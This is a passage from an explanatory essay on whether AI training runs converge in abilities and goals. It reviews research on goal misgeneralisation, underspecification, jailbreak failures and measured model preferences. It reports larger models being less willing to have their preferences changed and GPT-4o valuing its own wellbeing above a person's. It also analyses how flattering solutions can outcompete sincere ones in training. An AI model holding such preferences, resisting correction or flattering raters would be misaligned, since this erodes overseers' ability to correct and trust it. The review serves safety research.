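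Transformers were weaker at another task, in which the networks had to track the order of five objects as pairs of them swapped places. An eight-layer transformer trained on sequences of up to 40 swaps was perfect after 40 but right only 3% of the time after 64. An LSTM, an older design with a fixed-size state, was still perfect after 512.

Shared representations do not imply shared abilities. Nearest-neighbour scores show which inputs a network treats as alike, but its abilities also depend on finding the information it needs and computing with it. Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Usama and Chang in which the representations of different language models were very similar just before the models committed to an answer (0.875 on a scale up to 1) but much less similar afterwards (0.274). Conversely, Koepke and colleagues cite work in which models behaved alike despite having dissimilar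 representations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure is not enough to show that models share a picture of reality, and calls for tests based on tasks.

The experiment measured retrieval in fairly small models that could not write out their reasoning or use tools, so it doesn't show that abilities diverge in general. A model that can search a document with a tool needs much less memory of its own.

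### A world model that every general agent must have

A theorem gives a better reason to expect something in common among capable systems. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain an accurate model of its environment. It doesn't matter how anyone built or trained the agent. The theorem needs these assumptions:

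- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the current state in full. It takes a goal as an input and chooses actions without randomness, using the goal and what has happened so far.
- The goals are sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For example, a robot may have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.
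- For each of these goals, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

A world model here means an estimate of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to some other state. If $n$ is greater than 1, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch what it chooses can estimate each of these probabilities with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

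Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the agent always achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. If it can handle goals with 100 subgoals, the error is at most 0.07. With 1,000 subgoals, it is at most about 0.02.

The proof makes the agent choose between two bets. With the earlier machine, which pays out 70% of the time, an ideal agent has a goal it can achieve in either of two ways. It can commit to getting at most $r$ payouts in ten pulls, or to getting more than $r$, and its action reveals which it chose. If $r$ is 6, the agent should choose "more than 6", which happens 65% of the time. If $r$ is 7, it should choose "at most 7", which happens 62% of the time. An observer who knew nothing about the machine could raise $r$ one step at a time, see the agent switch at 7, and conclude that the payout rate is roughly between 0.65 and 0.74.

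More pulls narrow this range. An imperfect agent may choose the worse bet when the two are nearly equal, which makes the switching point less precise, but it can still be estimated. Repeating the procedure for every state and action recovers the whole model. Richens and colleagues tried a version of it on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average.

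The theorem allows agents to differ. An agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model. Agents can also be badly wrong about rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the bound for 100 subgoals and a 90% success rate allows an error of nearly 0.005. Real agents also rarely see the whole state of their environment, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments and to agents that act randomly.

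The theorem doesn't determine which goal an agent will pursue, because the goal is an input. The agent that wanted red tokens and the agent that wanted blue ones could contain exactly the same payout rates. Recovering an agent's goal from its behaviour is a separate problem, called inverse reinforcement learning, and the usual methods for it need a world model as an input.

The theorem fits Soares's picture of shared knowledge with a free parameter, but it is weak evidence for that picture because it assumes an agent that will work towards any goal it is given. It doesn't apply directly to an agent that has learned to pursue one fixed reward, or to the kind of network Belrose and Pope expect, which has no separate goal. It also shows only that the agent's choices contain the information. The agent need not use the information to plan, and two agents could store it in quite different ways.

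### Does learning one subject help with others?

According to the Goodfire essay, general ability lowers very many kinds of loss. If so, training on one demanding subject should often improve others, which is close to the gradient version of the claim. Mathematics and code are the usual test cases. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) explains that people expect wide benefits from code because it is logically consistent, built from smaller parts and less ambiguous than ordinary language.

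Some of the evidence supports convergence. In *PRECOCIAL* (2026), researchers pretrained networks on programs that an automatic search had selected to help with a particular task. Programs selected for two planning puzzles, Blocksworld and Sokoban, helped with four collections of ordinary text as much as programs selected for those collections did. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on any one of mathematics, science, logic or puzzles raised one small model's score on a mathematics test by about 20 percentage points.

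But the same model's skill at logic and puzzles hardly improved unless it trained on those subjects. One possible reason is that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining, which almost any practice at reasoning brought out. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares guaranteed minimum scores for models trained on mathematics, code, database queries or general reasoning, and reports a different pattern. Nine of the twelve combinations of training subject and test subject improved on the original model. Training on mathematics helped every other subject, but training on the other subjects did little for mathematics or made it worse. So some transfer is common, but its direction varies between studies.

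In other experiments, training helped mainly on tasks similar to the training material. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that training on mathematics improved results on other mathematics tests but helped much less with code, science and logic. The largest models got worse at one kind of logic puzzle as training went on. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a standard reinforcement learning method raised scores on the coding problems used for training but not on other coding benchmarks. Methods that focused on the model's failed answers did better on those other benchmarks.

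That last result suggests that some failures of transfer come from the training method rather than the subject. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that some models that improved at mathematics did not improve at other tasks, and that reinforcement learning transferred more than fine-tuning on worked examples. The kind of reward also matters. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, with a reward model scoring the responses, improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. Rewards for checkable answers, by contrast, improved open-ended writing and conversation only up to a point.

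The pretraining data mix involves trade-offs too. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models whose pretraining data was 25%, 35% or 45% code. Among models with a billion weights, those trained on more code did worse on two tests of everyday physical common sense (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77) and somewhat better on a test of social reasoning (0.51). A larger share of code leaves less room for other text, so the models may have done worse because they were trained on less text about the physical world, not because code itself was harmful. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) reports that the kinds of task a model learned most readily were not the ones that helped it most with code.

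The earlier toy model, in which every task rewards the same capability, is therefore too simple. Capability has many parts, and each task rewards some of them.

### What the convergence depends on

Task variety can produce convergence even when transfer is unreliable. Suppose each training task has a 10% chance of teaching any given skill. If two developers each use a single task, the chance that both models learn a particular skill is 1%. If each uses 50 independently chosen tasks, each model has a 99.5% chance of learning the skill, and both learn it about 99% of the time, even if the developers share no tasks. By the same reasoning, systems with narrow purposes need not converge, and Huh and colleagues exclude them from their convergence claim. A program that predicts protein shapes may share very little with one that keeps a car in its lane.

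Varied training can't give a model a skill that its architecture doesn't support, but developers can change the architecture. Chen and colleagues surveyed 140 released designs and found 61 hybrids, which combine attention with layers that keep a fixed-size state. In a typical hybrid, about a sixth of the layers could access the whole text. The hybrids with published results on a standard test of long-text retrieval scored between 84% and 95%, while one model with only a fixed-size state scored about 20%. The survey can't show whether developers chose hybrids for their abilities or because they cost less to run.

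Some of the convergence in abilities among today's systems comes from developers' choices rather than from gradient descent. Developers read the same papers, train on overlapping text and compare their models on the same benchmarks. When a model lacks an ability that competing models have, its developers can see this in the scores and change the data, the training method or the design. The same process could bring models' goals closer to what developers intend, but only where developers can measure the difference.

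The premise that different training setups lead to similar abilities is therefore reasonable for large models with varied data and enough memory to use what they read. It can hold even if the models' representations differ and not every loss rewards every skill. It is much less secure for narrow training, and even models trained on the same data can differ greatly in a basic ability such as retrieval.

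## Whether the training loss determines a model's goals

Training runs that reach the same loss often produce models that behave differently in situations outside their training, which would not happen if the loss determined a model's goals. In other experiments, separate runs produce models that behave alike, but in ways their developers never intended, so agreement between runs is not in itself a sign of alignment. Most of this work measures shortcuts and habits rather than goals, which are much harder to test.

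### Equal scores, different behaviour

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) is the best-known demonstration, from a time when language models were small. The researchers fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of those examples and in the random starting weights of a small final layer. On new examples of the same kind, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average.

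McCoy and colleagues then used sentences designed to expose shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether the same words appear in both will answer that it does. On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would score 50%. Some copies relied on the shortcut completely and others relied on it only partly, but their ordinary scores didn't show this difference. On five of the test's six main categories, however, the copies were fairly consistent.

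The general name for this problem is underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on fresh data of the kind they trained on. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found underspecification in every application they examined, from eye scans to medical records. In one experiment they trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

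They also pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but some models relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a fault in the data. As an example of a data fault, they cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink helped predict the diagnosis, so any model that fitted the data well would have used it. Retraining with a new seed would not have fixed the problem. In the earlier toy model, the ink marks correspond to the wrongly rewarded goal, and underspecification corresponds to the undetermined one.

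In the newest comparable study, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) examined safety training in language models with a billion weights. They started with models from three pretraining runs on each of 25 data sets and gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. They then measured how often each of the resulting 150 models failed to refuse some 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for separate runs on the same data and only slightly lower, at 0.779, for runs on different data.

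Repeating a pretraining run with its original seed still produced a model that differed from the original almost as much as one trained with a new seed, because graphics chips don't carry out their arithmetic in exactly the same way every time.

The runs still mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.811, partly because every model refuses the plainest requests. The choice of data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often a model failed overall, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the safety examples, although all three figures have wide margins of error. So the data seems to have the largest effect on the overall failure rate, while many of the particular failures depend on chance.

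Larger models may vary less between training runs. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of models trained from different seeds. The predictions converged early in training, then diverged, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smaller ones never did. On their main data set, Chang and colleagues found that the correlation between separate runs rose only slightly with size, from 0.784 for models with 150 million weights to 0.814 for models with a billion. All of these models are small by current standards.

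The post-training method also affects how much value preferences vary between seeds. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares three seeds for each of several methods. In all three language models tested, a measure of value preferences varied less between seeds after direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, than after ordinary fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning can add variation because runs with different seeds produce different answers and so receive different rewards.

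### A competent agent with the wrong target

A model that fails a grammar test has made a mistake, but it isn't pursuing some other goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) looked for cases closer to the claim about alignment. They define goal misgeneralisation as what happens when an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

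Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

Agents trained with different seeds learned the same wrong goal, which was to go right instead of reaching the coin. Both goals earned the same reward in training, so the data didn't determine which one the agents would learn. The copies of BERT varied in a similar situation, but these agents shared an inductive bias towards going right, perhaps because a direction is easier to learn than an object. A shared bias is worse for developers than random variation, because they can't fix it by training several agents and keeping the best.

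More varied training helped. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in a level. It took more variation to help an agent that had to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the top-right corner at first, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

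The choice of extra levels also matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an adversary that looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. They show that an adversary that picks the levels with the lowest scores can leave the wrong goal in place if even a perfect agent would do badly on some levels. All these remedies also require someone to know which features to vary. The designers of CoinRun knew that the coin was always at the end of the level, but the developers of a language model may not know what correlates with honesty in their training data.

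Some wrong targets do depend on the random seed. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, which suggested that agents generalise by colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified version for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They concluded that the agents detected the target through one colour channel of the image, that the choice of channel was arbitrary, and that retraining with a new seed could change which object an agent preferred.

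These preferences can still be orderly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then on another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. Nothing in the training determined which object an agent should prefer. Yet when the researchers gave each object a single score based on some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted about 90% of its other preferences.

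The agents' preferences also depended on their training history. After the second stage, the agents were still partly drawn to features of the first target, even if the second target didn't share them, and reversing the order of the stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the sequence of targets, using a simulation with only a few variables. So the loss in the final stage doesn't determine an agent's preferences, but a developer who knows the whole training history might be able to predict them. Predicting a language model's preferences would be much harder, because its training history includes a large part of the internet.

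Values from early training persist in language models too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models built on two families of pretrained language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In an earlier experiment, one developer had trained a reward model from each family on the same human preferences. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

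Christian and colleagues found that, among ten leading reward models, those based on Llama ranked words about success and ability higher, while those based on Gemma ranked words about love and friendship higher. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already differed in this way. When the researchers trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, the difference persisted. A model trained with a biased reward model can acquire the same bias.

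### Do different dispositions lie in different basins?

The experiments so far compare behaviour. Others ask whether networks that rely on different cues also lie in different parts of the loss landscape. Two trained networks are mode connected if we can gradually change the weights of one into the weights of the other without raising the loss along the way. They are linearly connected if the straight path works:

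$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B, \qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two networks' weights. If the loss rises along this path, there is a barrier between them.

Some barriers mean nothing. Suppose a network has to remove the sign from a number, so that 4 and −4 both give 4. It has three neurons, and each multiplies the input by its own weight and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. The network adds up the three outputs:

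$$f(x) = \max(0, w_1x) + \max(0, w_2x) + \max(0, w_3x)$$

The weights $(1, -1, 0)$ do this perfectly, because the first neuron handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. So do the weights $(-1, 1, 0)$, which swap the two neurons' roles. Changing the order of the neurons doesn't change what the network computes, a property called permutation symmetry. But halfway along the straight path between the two settings, all the weights are 0 and the network outputs 0 for every input. Researchers therefore have to match up the neurons that play the same role before they can tell whether a barrier reflects a real difference.

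The spare neuron also lets the weights move from $(1, -1, 0)$ to $(-1, 1, 0)$ by going through $(0, -1, 1)$ and then $(-1, 0, 1)$, and the network gives correct answers all the way. Large networks have a lot of spare capacity, which helps explain why paths of low loss so often connect them.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) applied these ideas to McCoy's copies of BERT. Copies that did well on the swapped sentences were linearly connected to one another, and so were copies that did badly. A barrier usually separated a good copy from a bad one, even in the loss on ordinary sentences. Models trained to recognise paraphrases formed similar groups. A model's group predicted its behaviour on the harder test much better than the sharpness of its minimum did.

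Juneja and colleagues call each group a basin, meaning a region where straight paths between models don't raise the loss. This isn't the same as a basin of attraction, but the two seem to be related here. In the paraphrase task, some models near the edge of the worse group drifted into the better one late in training, while those nearer the middle settled in more firmly. More training would probably not have moved those models into the better group. The barriers also don't seem to come from the order of the neurons, because the neurons were already lined up according to the matching method.

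McCoy's copies did not learn the rule the researchers wanted in either basin. Models in the smaller basin tended to ignore word order. Models in the larger one paid attention to sentence structure but tended to assume that a sentence implies every complete clause inside it, so that "if the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply that the artist slept. The two groups also differed somewhat in ordinary accuracy, so this is not a perfect case of equal loss with different behaviour.

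In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) created the difference on purpose by adding a small box to each picture in a data set, in a position that revealed what the picture showed. Networks trained on these pictures relied on the box, while networks trained on the originals ignored it. The researchers found no straight path of low loss between the two kinds of network, even after matching their neurons, but they easily found curved ones. They also argue that such a path must always exist if the networks have enough spare capacity.

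On this evidence, the different dispositions lie on the same valley floor, at points that a straight line doesn't connect, so a strict picture of separate wells would be wrong. The experiment can't show how often ordinary training would end at one point or the other, because the two kinds of network had different training data.

Lubana and colleagues' results on fine-tuning matter more for alignment. They took networks that had trained with the box in 60% of pictures and fine-tuned them on 2,500 pictures without it. Accuracy was then 75.7% on pictures with no box but 23.6% on pictures with the box in a random position, so the networks were still relying on it. The researchers also tried a method that moved the weights across a barrier and trained the network to treat pictures with and without the box alike. Accuracy was then 74.1% with no box and 73.4% with a randomly placed one. Safety training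 could similarly leave an unwanted disposition in place even when the model does well on it.

Earlier work on image classifiers found the opposite of what Juneja and colleagues report. Once researchers matched neurons across runs, separate runs on the same data nearly always ended in a single linearly connected basin. Juneja and colleagues suggest that image classifiers may depend mostly on local textures, which allow fewer competing strategies than grammar does. These studies are the closest direct tests of whether different dispositions occupy different basins, but they involve classifiers choosing between a few labels, which are very different from agents with goals.

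### Preferences that converge with scale

The main evidence that models' values converge comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models many pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which each model preferred. They then looked for a set of scores that would explain a model's choices. Each outcome $x$ has an average score $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the chance that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

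$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose $x$ 84% of the time.

These scores explained the choices of larger models better. Larger models also contradicted themselves less, and the chance that a model preferred A to B, B to C and C to A fell below 1% in the largest ones. Across model families, more capable models had more similar scores.

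The models' preferences across 150 proposals for US policy formed a tight cluster, which fits earlier reports that language models lean to the left. More capable models were mostly more opposed to gaining power by force, and they were less willing to have their strongest preferences changed in future. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. This is the most widely quoted result, but it isn't evidence of convergence because it concerns a single model.

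*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports even closer agreement. Ten leading models chose between responses to 3,000 everyday dilemmas, and the values behind their choices correlated at 0.99 or more for every pair of models. The correlation with 47 human participants was also 0.99. That comparison uses averages, so it could hide disagreements about individual dilemmas.

### What the critics answer

Critics mostly accept that the preferences are coherent but question whether they affect what models do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the measurement on seven newer models, and the fitted scores predicted 94% of held-back choices. They also asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition, and told them what a sponsor would fund if they won. Judges preferred work written for a prize the model had ranked high over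 work written for one it had ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the model to do well raised the figure to 76.8%.

This shows that the preferences don't motivate the models' work the way a salary would. They may still matter sometimes, since developers train models to do good work whatever the cause, and that training may have succeeded. The models' work did get worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work for which no prize was mentioned. Mazeika and colleagues also found that when the largest models answered open questions in their own words, they picked their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

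Another criticism is that asking a model what it values is a poor way to find out. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, the values that models claimed in a questionnaire correlated only 0.32 with the values they showed in the dilemmas, although people did little better at 0.41. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty describe its later actions much better than the preferences it states. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether surveys of models' cultural values measure something stable or depend on how the survey is designed, and concluded that the surveys have serious limitations. Mazeika and colleagues did vary the wording and reverse the order of the options, but they averaged the results, which can hide how much the individual answers varied.

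The form of the question may matter as well. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models for numbers, such as how much a particular person would pay for an item, and found that no single set of scores could reproduce the answers. The models were judging other people's preferences, so this result doesn't directly contradict the findings about models' own preferences.

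### Shared data and the intended values

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the convergence comes from pretraining on overlapping data. That is plausible, and similar post-training could add to it, because developers reward many of the same responses. If these similarities in training fully explain the convergence, we can infer little from it about intelligence in general, and models trained on very different text might converge on something else. A good test would compare the preferences of capable models whose training data hardly overlapped.

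The convergence is also incomplete. Christian and colleagues compared 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model. In every pairing, the Llama model leaned towards "Freedom" and the Gemma model towards "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size. So two model families can diverge on a particular value even as they become more alike across hundreds of outcomes.

Even if all models agreed with each other, they might not agree with their developers. For example, if every developer's raters reward flattery, every model may learn to flatter. The optimists' best evidence is the close match with human choices in everyday dilemmas and the growing opposition to coercive power, both of which most developers would want. But models may also have picked up the human self-interest that Dearnaley warned about. That could explain why larger models were less willing to have their preferences changed,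 the opposite of corrigibility. Mazeika and colleagues asked only about hypothetical futures, and they note that the answers don't mean today's models actively resist such changes.

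## What learning theory says about which solution training selects

The CoinRun agents shared an inductive bias towards going right instead of reaching the coin. According to the most developed theory of such biases, some solutions occupy far more volume in weight space than others, and training may find them more often for that reason alone. This explains much of why networks generalise at all, but no one has used it to rank goals by how likely training is to find them.

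### Random weights favour simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so any function the network might compute can be written as a list of 128 zeros and ones, and there are $2^{128}$ such lists, or about $3\times10^{38}$. They set the weights at random up to ten billion times, without any training, and counted how often each function appeared.

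If every function were equally likely, they would almost certainly never have seen the same one twice. In fact some functions kept coming up. The researchers estimate that the probabilities of different functions span about 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions were simple in the sense of having a short description, like a list of 128 zeros. Their probabilities stayed below a limit of the form

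$$P(f) \le 2^{-aK(f)+b}$$

where $K(f)$ is roughly the length of the shortest description of the function $f$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. A larger network that labelled photographs showed the same tendency.

A bias towards simple functions has to be very strong to make a network generalise, because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. Suppose there are $2^K$ functions of complexity $K$, and random weights produce each one with probability proportional to $2^{-0.8K}$. A particular function of complexity 20 is then about $2\times10^{19}$ times as likely as a particular function of complexity 100. But there are $2^{80}$ times as many functions of complexity 100, so as a group they are 65,536 times as likely as those of complexity 20.

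Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, found that an ordinary network's bias toward simple functions is just strong enough to cancel this growth in numbers. When they weakened the bias by drawing the random weights from a wider range, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions dominated as a group.

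They trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance on the other half. The ordinary network made far fewer mistakes than the weakened one on simple tasks, but both did badly on very complex tasks.

The same arithmetic applies to goals. The intended goal could be much more likely than any one rival but less likely than all the rivals combined.

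### How closely training follows random sampling

Developers don't draw random weights until a network happens to fit the data. They use gradient descent, which could have a bias of its own. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, therefore compared two probabilities for each function $f$ that fits a training set $S$. One is the share of training runs that end in $f$. The other is the chance that random weights compute $f$, given that they fit the data:

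$$P_B(f\mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

Here $P(f)$ is the chance that random weights compute $f$, and $P(S)$ is the chance that they compute any function that fits $S$. The share of training runs measures the size of a basin of attraction, while $P_B$ measures volume.

To estimate the first probability, the researchers trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network and recorded how each copy labelled a small test set. They estimated the second with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The two estimates agreed closely for several architectures and optimisers, on data including handwritten digits and film reviews. The researchers conclude that the bias comes mainly from the network's architecture. Changing the optimiser or the batch size had a small but measurable effect.

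This is good evidence that the volume and dynamics versions of the claim can agree, at least for small networks that choose between two labels, but it is weaker evidence about language models. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), an earlier version of the 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues point out that their approximation leaves out how networks learn new internal features. They also think that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably depends on biases well beyond simplicity. A difference too small to affect ordinary accuracy can still matter for alignment, as it did for McCoy's copies of BERT on the swapped sentences.

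### Singular learning theory

Counting how often each function appears is hopeless for a large network. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a measure of volume around a single solution. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted it to trained networks. Take a network at a minimum of the loss, and consider all the nearby weights whose loss is within a small amount $\epsilon$ of that minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume $V$ of this region shrinks too, usually according to

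$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Halving $\epsilon$ divides the volume by $2^\lambda$, so specifying a point in the region takes $\lambda$ more bits. A solution with a lower $\lambda$ keeps a larger fraction of its volume as we require a better fit, and is simpler in the theory's sense.

If the data determines all $d$ weights of a network, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. Every direction in which the weights can change without raising the loss lowers $\lambda$. In the earlier model that scored answers by truth and believability, the loss was $(w_1+w_2-1)^2$, which is zero along a line. The region of low loss is a strip around that line with a width proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If we add a true answer that the rater would doubt and score it correctly, only $(1,0)$ fits, so the data determines both weights and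 $\lambda$ rises to 1.

This measure avoids one of the problems with sharpness. In the earlier network that multiplies its input by two weights, the equivalent settings $(1,1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ differ about fiftyfold in curvature, but $\lambda$ is 1/2 at both. Lau and colleagues prove that $\lambda$ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables.

The theory describes Bayesian learning, which starts with a probability distribution over weights, called the prior, and updates it on the data. The result is called the posterior. A setting of the weights with average loss $L$ on $n$ examples gets a factor of $e^{-nL}$, where the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct output. This factor falls quickly once the loss is more than about $1/n$ above the minimum. The part of a region that counts therefore has a volume of roughly $(1/n)^\lambda$.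 Multiplying this by $e^{-nL}$ and taking minus the logarithm gives the region's free energy:

$$F \approx nL + \lambda\log n$$

The posterior probability of a region is proportional to $e^{-F}$, where $F$ is the region's free energy, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Better fit to the data and greater simplicity each lower a solution's free energy.

### When a better score beats a simpler solution

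Suppose two solutions have the same loss on a million examples, and their values of $\lambda$ are 10 and 12. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so the free energy of the simpler solution is lower by $2\times13.8$, or 27.6. This makes it $e^{27.6}$, or about $10^{12}$, times as probable. Yet the gap in $\lambda$ is only what we would get if the data determined four more weights.

The more complex solution can cancel these odds if its total score is better by 27.6, or about 0.00003 per example. If the two solutions differ on only one example in 10,000, the complex one has to give the correct output about 1.3 times the probability that the simple one does on those examples.

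The amount of data matters a great deal. The table assumes that the more complex solution has a lower loss by exactly 0.00003 per example:

| Training examples | More probable solution | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Simpler | 500 million to 1 |
| 1 million | Better-scoring | 11 to 1 |
| 10 million | Better-scoring | $10^{116}$ to 1 |

In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) compares this switch to a phase transition in physics. With little data, most of the probability lies in the broad region with slightly higher loss. At a critical amount of data, it jumps to the narrow region with lower loss.

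This partly supports the Goodfire essay's claim that less aligned solutions win because they score slightly better. In the Bayesian theory, a solution with any lasting advantage in loss eventually wins, however small the advantage. To see how soon this could happen with the agreeable system, suppose that sincerity and agreeableness conflict in 1% of comparisons, and that raters choose the agreeable answer in 60% of those. The agreeable solution predicts this rate correctly, while the sincere one predicts 40%, so their average losses differ by about 0.0008. If the sincere solution is simpler by 2 in $\lambda$, the agreeable one overtakes it after about 25,000 comparisons.

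If the sincere solution were simpler by 200, the agreeable solution would need about 3.7 million comparisons to overtake it. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, or whether the sincere solution is simpler at all. If it isn't, both terms of the free energy favour the agreeable solution, and more data increases its advantage. Much smaller penalties could be harmless in practice. If a system loses 0.00001 per example by considering whether its maths problems do any good, but is simpler by 2, it would remain favoured until about 3 million examples.

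These calculations need a fixed set of independent examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples, so the formula doesn't apply directly. Belrose and Pope note that reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model amounts to Bayesian inference in which rewards are the evidence. But that inference is about which outputs to produce, whereas $\lambda$ concerns weights.

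### Where gradient descent may depart from the theory

Singular learning theory gives precise results for Bayesian prediction. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it "a central open question" whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), an early attempt at a link, sets out conditions under which stochastic gradient descent would sample from the Bayesian posterior. The random noise from small batches would have to be equally strong in every direction, stay the same throughout training, and have the right overall strength. Real training noise is not so uniform. A modified method that adds suitable noise does sample from the posterior in principle, but Scherlis and Belrose point out that this would take unrealistically long.

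They doubt that gradient descent samples fairly within a single low-loss region because it shrinks the distance to the minimum exponentially faster along steep directions than along shallow ones. In the earlier toy model with one capability and one goal, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 and plenty of data, the Bayesian posterior is ten times wider in the goal direction than in the capability direction. If networks start with equal spread in both directions and are trained by gradient descent, by time 10 their spread is about 20,000 times wider in the goal direction. The posterior for the goal would be centred on what the task rewards, while most of the trained networks would still have goals close to their initial ones.

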